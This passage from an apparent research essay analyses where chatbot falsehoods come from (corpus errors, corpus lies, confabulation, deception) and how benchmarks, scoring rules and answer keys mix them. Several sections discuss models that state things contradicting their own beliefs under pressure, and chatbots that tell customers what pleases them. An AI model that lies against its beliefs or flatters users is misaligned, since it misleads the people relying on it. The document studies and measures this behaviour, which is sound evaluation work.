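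These categories don't match the decomposition exactly. Ravichander and colleagues put false text in the same category as true text that a model has taken out of context. For example, a programmer's code may correctly mention a private package that a chatbot then wrongly recommends to strangers. A corpus can also contain both the right university and a wrong one, so finding the right one doesn't rule out a corpus error.

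The result also depends on what the tester searches for. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched a training corpus for phrases from three sets of questions. Nearly every pair of tokens appeared, but between 39% and 55% of the key phrases never did. One missing phrase was "completion of tower of london", though a document could easily give the Tower's completion date without using those words. A tester who relies on such phrases will miss sources and overstate R.

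People who judge whether an author was lying will make mistakes too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies a survey model of measurement error to human labels. It separates the difficulty of an item, the habits of the person labeling it, and passing influences such as fatigue. This requires several people to each label the same items more than once. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and reviewed the labels two months later. Error rates differed more between items than between people when the team counted departures from the consensus label as errors, but more between people when it counted labels that people gave and later rejected. If only one person sorted the 60 sources, and did so once, the tester couldn't tell how far the split of 45 and 15 reflected that person's habits.

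### How the counts can move

Suppose that in 20 of the 70 cases of confabulation the chatbot invents the same answer every time. The tester will then record 110 false beliefs instead of 90, and 50 unstable cases instead of 70. The search finds no source for the 20 inventions, so R rises to 50 even though the reasons for the chatbot's errors haven't changed. A tester who finds 70 unstable cases and 30 beliefs without a source therefore can't rule out that all 30 are stable inventions, which would bring the true number of confabulations to 100.

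Suppose instead that the tester rewrites the prompts to give the chatbot more reasons to lie, and the chatbot then makes false statements on 60 questions it had answered correctly.

| Source | Original example | 20 stable inventions | More pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus errors | 45 (22.5%) | 45 (22.5%) | 45 (17.3%) |
| Corpus lies | 15 (7.5%) | 15 (7.5%) | 15 (5.8%) |
| Confabulations | 70 (35.0%) | 50 (25.0%) | 70 (26.9%) |
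| Deceptions from a correct belief | 30 (15.0%) | 30 (15.0%) | 90 (34.6%) |
| Mixed cases | 10 (5.0%) | 10 (5.0%) | 10 (3.8%) |
| Residual errors | 30 (15.0%) | 50 (25.0%) | 30 (11.5%) |
| All untrue answers | 200 | 200 | 260 |

Under more pressure, deception becomes the largest source of untruth and the share of corpus errors falls, even though the chatbot and its training text haven't changed. The shares depend on the set of prompts as well as the chatbot, so a tester can't report them as properties of the chatbot alone.

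How a question is asked can also affect how often people answer it falsely. In *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned University of Maryland graduates to answer a survey through a phone interviewer, an automated phone system or a website, and compared their answers with their transcripts. Among those who had received a D or an F, 31.5% denied it to the interviewer, 28.8% to the automated system, and 20.0% on the website.

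Stable inventions are hard to detect, but some evidence suggests that telling models to admit uncertainty can help. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two small models had answered wrongly and asked them again in about ten other wordings. At least one attempt was right for 62% of the questions, while the models were wrong and confident every time for 36%. When the team told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, this second group shrank to 4%, and the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of the rest.

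Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", but some of them could be myths that the models learned from their training text. The drop from 36% to 4% suggests that most were not firm beliefs, since a model that has learned a myth is unlikely to express doubt about it. The evidence is only suggestive, because one expression of doubt was enough to remove a question from the group, and the instruction may have made the models express doubt about things they had learned. A tester could still try the same instruction on the 30 beliefs without a source, and those that the chatbot abandons are probably inventions.

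The 62% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a single right answer counted as evidence of knowledge. Lucky guesses could qualify, and adding more wordings can only enlarge the group counted as known. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the persistent errors as an upper limit on the knowledge that a model can't access.

### What survey statisticians do with repeated answers

Survey researchers usually don't know the true answer either. One of their methods is to reinterview some of the same people with the same questions. *Simple Response Variance* (Biemer, 2004) reviews the Census Bureau model that Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz, Max Bershad and others developed in the early 1960s for interpreting the results.

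The model treats each answer to a yes-or-no question as the toss of a coin. Person i says yes with probability Pᵢ, which is 0 or 1 for someone who always gives the same answer. The average of Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) over everyone is the simple response variance. If g is the share of people whose two answers differ, g/2 is an estimate of this variance. To judge whether g is large, statisticians divide it by the share of differing answers that they would expect by chance:

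index of inconsistency = g / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Here a is the share who said yes in the interview and b the share who said yes in the reinterview.

In a 1998 rehearsal for the US census, 6.8% of 40,519 people reported more than one race on the census form, but only 3.4% did so in a reinterview. About 8.1% changed their answer, compared with 9.8% expected by chance, so the index of inconsistency was about 83%. That would make the answers nearly random if both rounds had the same error rates, as the calculation assumes. But people filled in the census form themselves and spoke to an interviewer the second time, so the error rates may have differed. When Biemer allowed them to differ, the index was 45% for the census form and 94% for the reinterview.

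The calculation also assumes that an error in one round doesn't make the same error more likely in the next. People often remember what they said before and repeat it. A chatbot in a new conversation has no such memory, unless its software carries over earlier chats. But its parameters are the same, so whatever caused the error the first time will probably cause it again.

A reinterview measures only how much answers vary, so someone who gives the same wrong answer twice adds nothing to g. In the example, repeating the questions would reveal the 70 unstable cases but none of the 90 stable false beliefs.

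A variant by the statistician Guggenmoos-Holzmann, which Biemer describes, fits chatbots better. It divides people into a "conclusive" group, who always give the same answer, and an "inconclusive" group, who answer at random. On yes-or-no questions where guesses split evenly, an inconclusive person will give the same answer twice half the time by chance, so a tester who sees 35 pairs of answers that disagree should infer 70 inconclusive cases. With birthdays, two random guesses almost never agree, so the correction is tiny. The method doesn't work for invented answers that stay the same each time, because they aren't random guesses.

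Latent class models are meant to estimate error rates when the truth is unknown. Suppose researchers ask people two yes-or-no questions about the same fact. The percentages of people who give each of the four possible pairs of answers add up to 100, so only three of them are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of people for whom the fact is true, and how often each question produces a false yes and a false no. A third question gives seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, so the researchers can solve for all of them. The solution is correct only if, among people with the same true status, an error on one question doesn't make an error on another more likely.

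Kreuter and colleagues checked this method against the transcripts. They asked the graduates about bad grades in three ways, one of them deliberately vague. The true rates of denial were 59% for the vague question and 26% and 25% for the other two. The latent class model estimated them at 45%, 2% and 1%. Many graduates who hid a bad grade once probably hid it every time, so the model classified them as having none. The model still correctly identified the vague question as the worst, and its estimate that 55% of the graduates had a bad grade was closer to the true 60% than the answers to any single question.

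A chatbot that gives the same false denial to every neutral question would cause the same error in such a model. Consistent answers are evidence of a belief only if the reason for lying is absent from some of the questions.

Direct tests on language models show how badly the independence assumption can fail. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small and mid-sized models judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times per answer. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same answer, N judgments carry as much information as

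N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten judgments and a ρ of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. On test items that were half right and half wrong, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth fewer than two.

A standard latent class model ignored this correlation, and its 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers missed the value based on human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. A version that estimated the correlation had intervals that contained the right value about 90% of the time on the balanced items. But without human labels, even this version assumes that models accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so it can't detect a judge that is systematically wrong.

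If the tester has some labeled cases, the method of Chen and colleagues gives a range without assuming independence. Suppose a lie detector catches at least a share a of lies and passes at least a share b of other replies. If it flags a share w of the untrue replies, the share of lies θ must satisfy

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a

With a = 0.8, b = 0.9 and 50 of the 200 replies flagged, θ is between 17% and 31%, or 34 to 62 replies. The correct number in the example is 40, the sum of the 30 deceptions and the 10 mixed cases.

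The range is only as accurate as the values of a and b. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors can do much worse on lies a model learned in training than on lies it tells when instructed. If this detector catches only half the lies, the upper limit rises to 50%, or 100 replies.

### Causes that depend on each other

Suppose a propagandist publishes 50 pages that make a false claim about a war. If the training text also has 950 accurate pages on the same point, the false version makes up 5% of the pages on it, and a chatbot that always gives the most probable answer will get it right. If there are only 10 accurate pages, the false version makes up 83%, and the chatbot will repeat it every time. Hu and colleagues cite other research that also finds false text can prevail where correct facts are rare or where writers express them inconsistently.

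The false answer in the second case has two causes, the propaganda and the shortage of accurate text. A search would trace it to the propaganda and count it as a corpus lie. That correctly describes where the words came from, but it may poorly predict what happens if the developer deletes the pages. Suppose 10 of the 15 corpus lies in the example are about topics with no other text. After the deletion, the chatbot might make up an answer to 6 of these questions and abstain on 4. If it gets the other 5 right, the total falls by 9 instead of 15, from 200 to 191, and confabulations rise from 70 to 76.

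Training can also make a model memorize claims it made up. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded them when the final answer was right. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning often contained made-up claims even when the answer was correct. The reward applied to the whole text, so it reinforced those claims too.

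Atmakuru and Goyal turned each made-up claim into a multiple-choice question and tested models saved before and after they received the reward. The rate at which models chose the claim rose by 4.83 points on average. For similar, unrewarded claims about questions outside the training set, it rose by 0.17 points. Models learned the claims they had made and then retracted about as well as the others. They also became less likely to abstain on questions about the rewarded claims.

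The comparison with unrewarded claims is good evidence that the reward caused the effect. The effect is modest, though, and choosing a claim from a list is easier than volunteering it. If the model came to hold such a claim firmly enough, a tester who saw only the finished model would find a stable false belief with no source in the training text and classify it under R, even though it began as a confabulation.

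When causes of error overlap, the credit each repair gets depends on the order in which the repairs are made. Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the example can correct its false beliefs and train it to stop contradicting what it believes. This case excludes lies that happen to be true.

If the developer removes the habit first, this fixes the 30 deceptions, and the total falls from 200 to 170. Correcting the beliefs then fixes 100 more answers (the 90 repeated beliefs and the 10 mixed cases). If the developer corrects the beliefs first, this fixes only the 90 repeated beliefs, because the chatbot still contradicts its belief in the mixed cases. Removing the habit then fixes 40 more answers (the 30 deceptions and the 10 mixed cases).

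| Order of repair | Answers fixed by removing the habit | Answers fixed by correcting beliefs | Untrue answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit first | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Beliefs first | 40 | 90 | 70 |

The 10 mixed cases account for the whole difference. Either cause is enough to make those answers false, so the correction is attributed to whichever repair is made last. For the war propaganda, either deleting the false pages or adding a thousand accurate ones might be enough to stop the false answer, so the correction is attributed to whichever is done first.

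The developer could average the two orders and assign 35 answers to the habit and 95 to the beliefs, but that split is a convention, not a measurement. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to divide a model's labeling errors between the ambiguity of the task and the faults of the model. If people err on a share h of items and the model on a share m, the rule attributes m × h/(h + m) to the task. When both err on 30% of items, it attributes 15 percentage points to the task and 15 to the model, even if people and the model made the same errors on the same items. The equation for U needs no such rule because it keeps the mixed cases as a separate category.

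### What testers can measure now

Statements that contradict a belief are the easiest to separate, because the method needs only questions and answers, so a tester can use it on any chatbot, even one whose developer keeps everything else secret. The method will miss lies that the chatbot tells consistently whenever a topic comes up. Showing that training caused lies also requires a second version of the model. Researchers can make one if the model's parameters are public, as Atmakuru and Goyal did, but usually only the developer can make one for a leading commercial chatbot.

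Testers can also measure unstable confabulation on any chatbot by asking open-ended questions repeatedly. This will usually underestimate total confabulation because it misses stable inventions, which testers can study with questions about made-up people. It can also overestimate confabulation, because a chatbot that samples its answers may alternate between the broken-mirror superstition and the truth. The false answer then looks like unstable confabulation even though it comes from the training text. A careful tester would search the training text for the 70 unstable answers as well as the 90 stable ones.

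That search is possible only for models with public training text, such as those OLMoTrace covers. For these models, it gives a rough estimate of E + L. When a developer keeps the training text secret, outsiders can count the 90 false beliefs but can't divide them into corpus errors, corpus lies and residual errors. They can search public web collections instead, but a match shows only that the model could have learned the claim from public text.

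Researchers cannot yet separate corpus lies from corpus errors in general, even when the training text is public. Ravichander and colleagues sort false claims by what the text contains, not by whether its author was honest. The exceptions are cases with outside records, such as the newspaper articles that researchers had traced to Chinese government scripts. A tester who could establish intent for only 20 of the 60 sources, say 12 mistakes and 8 lies, should report those and leave the other 40 undivided. The 40 may not split in the same proportion, since the lies that researchers expose may differ from the rest.

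Nobody can measure residual error (R) as a whole, because it is whatever the other methods fail to explain, but some parts of it are measurable. A tester can count reasoning errors by asking questions that contain all the necessary facts, and can find errors copied from fetched pages by switching off web search. If R is still large after that, the most likely explanations are stable inventions and sources that the search missed.

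## How do benchmarks mix the sources together?

Separating the sources takes several methods, but most published benchmarks use one kind of question and produce one or two scores. The table shows which sources probably account for most of the false answers in five well-known benchmarks.

| Test | Main sources of false answers | What the test reports |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Corpus errors and corpus lies | Share of answers that are truthful |
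| SimpleQA | Confabulations | Shares right, wrong and not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience | Confabulations | Accuracy, a "hallucination rate", and an index that combines right and wrong answers |
| HalluLens | Confabulations | Rates of hallucination and refusal on several tasks |
| MASK | Deceptions and mixed cases | Share of lies, and accuracy of beliefs |

TruthfulQA's questions cover things that people often get wrong, so the training text usually contains the false answer. Some of these falsehoods are superstitions that people repeat sincerely, while others are conspiracy theories that somebody may have made up on purpose. The score counts both as untruthful, along with any answer the model invents. Because "No comment" gets full marks for truthfulness, a developer can raise the score either by correcting the model's beliefs or by teaching it to say less. The test misses most deception because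 its questions give the model little reason to lie.

SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Few people have written anything about such facts, true or false, so most wrong answers are probably confabulations. But the test gives the same mark to a wrong date the model learned from a web page as to one it made up. It records abstentions separately, which Shi and colleagues see as a reward for appropriate abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that people often quote only the accuracy figure, which the test's creators did not intend. That figure does not distinguish abstentions from false answers.

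AA-Omniscience is a similar test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. This rate combines confabulations with corpus errors and corpus lies, although its name suggests guessing. For example, a model that has learned a false date and states it with full confidence also adds to the rate.

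HalluLens (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating confabulation. It defines a hallucination as an answer that conflicts with the training text or the user's prompt, so a model that repeats a common myth isn't hallucinating. Some questions are about things that don't exist, so any confident description must be invented. Other questions come from Wikipedia, which is an imperfect substitute for the training text because a model that learned a mistake from another website would still fail.

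Only MASK measures a model's belief separately from its statement, so it can distinguish deception from error. It doesn't identify where a mistaken belief came from, so its accuracy figure combines corpus errors, corpus lies and inventions that the model repeats consistently. The share of lies it measures also depends on pressure prompts that the testers wrote, and doesn't show how often a model lies to ordinary users.

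None of the five benchmarks separates corpus errors from corpus lies, because comparing an answer with the truth doesn't show whether the person who first wrote the falsehood believed it.

### What 50 benchmarks test

Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks on three dimensions to look for gaps across the field. One is the degree of goal-directedness, which runs from trained habits to strategic deception. Another is the object, or what the model misrepresents, which can be the world or its own confidence, reasoning, sources or abilities. A model that deceives strategically can also misrepresent its promises and aims.

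The remaining dimension is the mechanism. A chatbot that tells a customer "Trials have shown that this supplement cures anxiety" when no such trials exist is fabricating. If it recommends the supplement without mentioning that trials found no benefit, it misleads by omission. It could also say that most people in a trial felt calmer after taking the supplement, which might be true even if people who took a dummy pill felt just as calm. Shi and colleagues call a true statement that misleads through framing or emphasis a pragmatic distortion.

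They report that all 50 benchmarks test fabrication, nine (18%) test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion. Their tables give slightly different counts, though the difference hardly affects the conclusion. The tables list 49 benchmarks that test fabrication and ten (20%) that test omission. The fabrication count is 49 because they code AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, under omission alone.

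The three benchmarks that touch on distortion are WOLF, in which models play a hidden-role game; ELEPHANT, which measures flattery; and PersuSafety, which tests for unethical persuasion. None focuses on distortion. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of grading. Someone has to specify what the model should have said to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for distortion. They suggest that designers of factual tests add parallel versions that check whether the model reports all the relevant facts and presents them fairly.

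U, the share of untrue replies, also leaves out omissions and distortions, so a developer who rewards a model only for a low U may get more of them. Almost no existing benchmark would detect the increase.

The survey is less useful for separating the sources of false statements. It codes 29 benchmarks as behavioral, 20 as strategic and one as ambiguous, and the behavioral group includes tests of invented facts, popular misconceptions and sycophancy. TruthfulQA, SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and HalluLens all get the same code for mechanism, goal-directedness and audience, although their false answers have different origins. MASK is coded as strategic, but a model that lies under pressure out of habit would get the same score as one that lies as part of a plan. Shi and colleagues say that the distinction depends on the best explanation for an output, not on the output itself, so it is hard to see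 how a benchmark that records only outputs could belong to either group.

### How the denominator changes a ranking

Two models can give the same number of false answers and have very different hallucination rates. Let W be the number of wrong answers and N the number of questions the model declines. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is then

hallucination rate = W / (W + N)

Here are two invented models that each answer 1,000 questions.

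| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Declined | 100 | 600 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 22% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 67% | 25% |

The models tie on the first percentage, X looks better on the second, and Y looks better on the third. A user who has an answer in hand should care most about the share of attempts that are wrong, since Y's answers are right no more than half the time. The hallucination rate covers only the questions for which a model doesn't have the right answer. X has fewer of these questions but gives wrong answers to a larger share of them.

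Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

We can use these rates to estimate the share of all questions that each model answered falsely. In September, the most accurate model on the test answered 67% of questions correctly. If GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than that, it missed at least 33% of the questions and gave false answers to at least 59% of those, or about 19% of the total. The same calculation gives at least 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Whatever their accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers to at most 11% of all questions and Gemini 4 Argon to at most 4%. So the Google models almost certainly gave fewer false answers on this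 test than the other two.

The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is much less certain. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 67% of all questions right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 60%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have given false answers to 19% and Claude Opus 5.5 to 20%, even though Claude's hallucination rate is nine points lower.

The test's main score is an index from −100 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. By September 2026 the top score was 44.

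Rankings by this index can differ sharply from rankings by hallucination rate. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and an index score of 43. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined 9%, so its hallucination rate was about 73%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. Few people would choose it over Claude Fable 5.1 as a source of information.

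Google's models show a similar contrast. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists Carbon's higher hallucination rate as a drawback: 11%, up from 4% for the older Argon. Yet Carbon had the highest AA-Omniscience score of any model at its release, presumably because it gained more right answers than wrong ones.

A hallucination rate can also change a lot while knowledge barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Most of that drop must have come from the new model declining questions that the earlier model would have answered wrongly.

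### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages models from declining to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model that guesses somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and a model that replies "I don't know" has none. Guessing is better however unsure the model is, because some possible answer always has a chance of being right. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses when unsure will score higher than one that declines.

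The team examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (programming), and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations can get a 5 or 6.

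Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues show that calibration error can't replace a count of false answers, because a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has a perfect calibration score.

The team chose the ten benchmarks in mid-2025 from influential tests, not from all tests. But there is some separate evidence that training for right answers discourages abstention. Shi and colleagues report that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at abstaining on AbstentionBench, which draws on 20 datasets.

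A familiar remedy from human exams is to deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Let the penalty be L, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from guessing. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester therefore sets

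L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues state this formula in the preprint but mistakenly print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points on average by guessing, although its instructions are to abstain. With the correct penalty of 3, it would lose 0.2 points on average.

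The journal version of the article calls for "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about an elevator's capacity. With the rule stated in the question, a model can guess when a wrong answer would do little harm and abstain otherwise.

### A trial of open rubrics

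Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
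|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy in the first column of scores, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would leave it out. When the question states the rule, the check raises every score.

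When the question said that wrong answers carried no penalty, the team changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The resulting gains in accuracy show that a system can adapt to a stated rule, not that accuracy scoring stopped penalizing abstention. The check also raised net scores when the question didn't state the rule, so deducting points was enough to reward caution. Stating the rule helped most when there was no check. For example, it raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22.

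Telling the models the rule didn't make them cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. A model might learn to be careful only when a question mentions penalties. Sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained also ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess".

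The Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking by Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. One of its nine tests, the AA-Omniscience index, in effect deducts a point for each. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high overall score partly to fewer hallucinations. A developer can therefore now climb at least one main leaderboard by making a model guess less, though this doesn't mean that Google did so for that reason.

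Penalties for guessing mainly discourage confabulation, where the model has some sign that it doesn't know. If a model has learned a myth and is 95% sure of it, stating the myth is still its best choice even with a penalty of 9. A penalty would discourage deception only if the test gave the model a reason to lie, and SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience give it no such reason.

### When a merged score guides repair

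A hypothetical model takes a test with 1,000 questions, 200 of which give it a reason to lie. It knows the answers to 60% of each kind of question. It makes up a false answer whenever it doesn't know the true one, and it lies half the time when it knows the answer but has a reason to lie. Its developer then trains it on more facts, so that it knows 80% of the answers, and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
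|---|---|---|
| True answers | 540 | 720 |
| Confabulations | 400 | 200 |
| Deceptions | 60 | 80 |
| "Truthfulness" score | 54% | 72% |
| Share of lies when it knows the answer and has a reason to lie | 50% | 50% |

The score rises by 18 points, although the model lies just as readily as before and tells 20 more lies because it knows more truths that it can contradict. The developer might wrongly announce that the model has become more honest. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

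The merged score would also distort the choice of what to fix. If the developer had instead stopped the original model from lying, the score would have risen only from 54% to 60%. Anyone who wanted the highest score for a given amount of work would probably choose the extra facts.

Knowledge and caution are just as easy to confuse. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini, but nearly all of that gap came from GPT-5-mini declining to answer more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty, o4-mini got 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong, and GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The models had about the same knowledge, so teaching o4-mini more facts would not have addressed the main difference between them.

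### The case for a single score

For many purposes the cause of a falsehood doesn't matter. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court in New York in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who had submitted citations to cases that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers would have been in just as much trouble if the chatbot had copied the citations from a hoax website or had produced them despite having information that showed they were false. Shi and colleagues' broad definition of deception, which requires no plan to deceive, reflects similar reasoning.

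A single score is also easier to measure because a tester can compute it for any chatbot without seeing the training text, reading activations or deciding what counts as a belief. In the earlier example of 2,000 false replies, the rule for assigning beliefs greatly affected the number of lies but not the total. Someone choosing between two finished chatbots may reasonably prefer to use the total rather than a breakdown they can't trust.

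But the argument from harm doesn't support counting every falsehood equally. By that argument, an invented elevator limit should lower a model's score far more than an invented acronym, but most benchmarks give them the same weight. To make a score reflect harm, a tester has to decide how harmful each error is, which is difficult for a general test because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

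The cause of the errors also affects how well a score predicts future harm. Suppose a store tests two chatbots on neutral questions about its products, and both give false answers 5% of the time. One lacks some of the product information, while the other has the information but has learned to say whatever pleases the customer. If customers then ask hopeful questions, such as "This heater is safe to leave on overnight, right?", the second chatbot's error rate could be much higher than 5%. The store could still use a single score if it tested the chatbots with the kinds of questions its customers ask, including hopeful ones.

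## How much of a measured error rate comes from the test itself?

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers on a benchmark are marked untrue. Some of those answers may have been true, for example because the answer key contains mistakes or the grader rejected a right answer for its phrasing. Even if every answer is marked correctly, the questions may be unlike the ones people ask. A benchmark is a survey of the model, so a tester can look for these errors where a survey statistician would.

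### Do the questions resemble real ones?

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, and 119 of them ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who cleaned up the test to make *SimpleQA Verified*, suspect that the question writers had poor incentives and note that 32.8% of the questions ask for a date.

Suppose a model is wrong on 50% of questions about dates and 20% of all others. Its error rate on SimpleQA's mix of questions would be about 30%. If only 5% of its users' questions were about dates, its error rate in use would be 21.5%. The 8-point gap is coverage error, and adding more questions in the same mix would not reduce it.

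In real conversations, the hallucination rate can vary widely by topic. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 dialogues between users and 25 models and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 exchanges. The rate was 60% for exchanges about math and numbers, and also 60% for those about dates and times. About a third of the hallucinations conflicted with what the user had written, rather than being false claims about the world.

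A test built from real users' questions may still be unrepresentative. *K-Bench* (2026) describes two tests whose tasks were selected from real requests. WildBench contains 1,024 challenging tasks chosen from more than a million chats, and RealClawBench contains only tasks that a program could check. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gave credit on four of eight criteria to Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies. It gave credit on only one to Arena-Hard, which its developers built by filtering Chatbot Arena's prompts.

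The measured error rate can also depend on the software used to run the test. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that a score from a developer interface also applies to the chatbot that the public uses.

### How many questions are enough?

If a model gives untrue answers to 20% of 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

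and the margin of error is about 2.5 points. For a component that makes up 1% of answers, the margin is about 0.6 points, more than half the size of the estimate.

Similar questions provide less information than this formula assumes. If a model's results on any two of the Colombian questions have a correlation of 0.1, the 119 questions provide only as much information as 119 / (1 + 118 × 0.1), or about nine, independent questions.

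Running the same questions again doesn't solve the problem either. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, bases its margins of error on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those margins separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing recalculated the margins to include variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, and they then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

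### Wrong answer keys

After reducing SimpleQA to 1,218 questions, Haas and colleagues checked its answers against the sources its writers had cited and the results of models with web search. They removed 101 questions (8.3%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and then 44 more (3.9% of the rest) where sources disagreed about a number by more than 5%. They also corrected some answers and replaced exact figures with acceptable ranges. The original grader had marked a model wrong for answering that 8,333 UN volunteers served in 2019, because the key gave 8,282.

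These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The score averages two accuracy rates, one for all questions and one for those the model attempted. The team then dropped the easiest questions to leave developers more room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. The model had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so two changes of several points nearly canceled out.

The 145 questions that the team removed are about 12% of the 1,218, but the original test may have had a lower share of faulty questions. The team had earlier favored questions on which three leading models were all marked wrong, which tends to happen when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model is marked wrong on all 20 and answers 10% of the other 980 incorrectly. It then fails 118 questions, and keeping only those 118 raises the share of faulty questions from 2%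 to 17%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) probably had the same problem with *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test of easy questions. They wrote questions that at least one model had failed, and started with 315 groups of similar questions. They removed 64 groups that people found too hard, then dropped 115 of the remaining 251 for reasons such as ambiguity, wrong answers or grading problems.

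A tester can find questions whose labels may be wrong by looking for unusual patterns in many models' answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with a statistical method from educational testing. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. The paper also traces some errors to older datasets whose labels later benchmarks copied.

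*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to find doubtful labels, which people then reviewed. This can catch wrong labels that the models reject, but it may miss one that repeats a myth the models have also learned.

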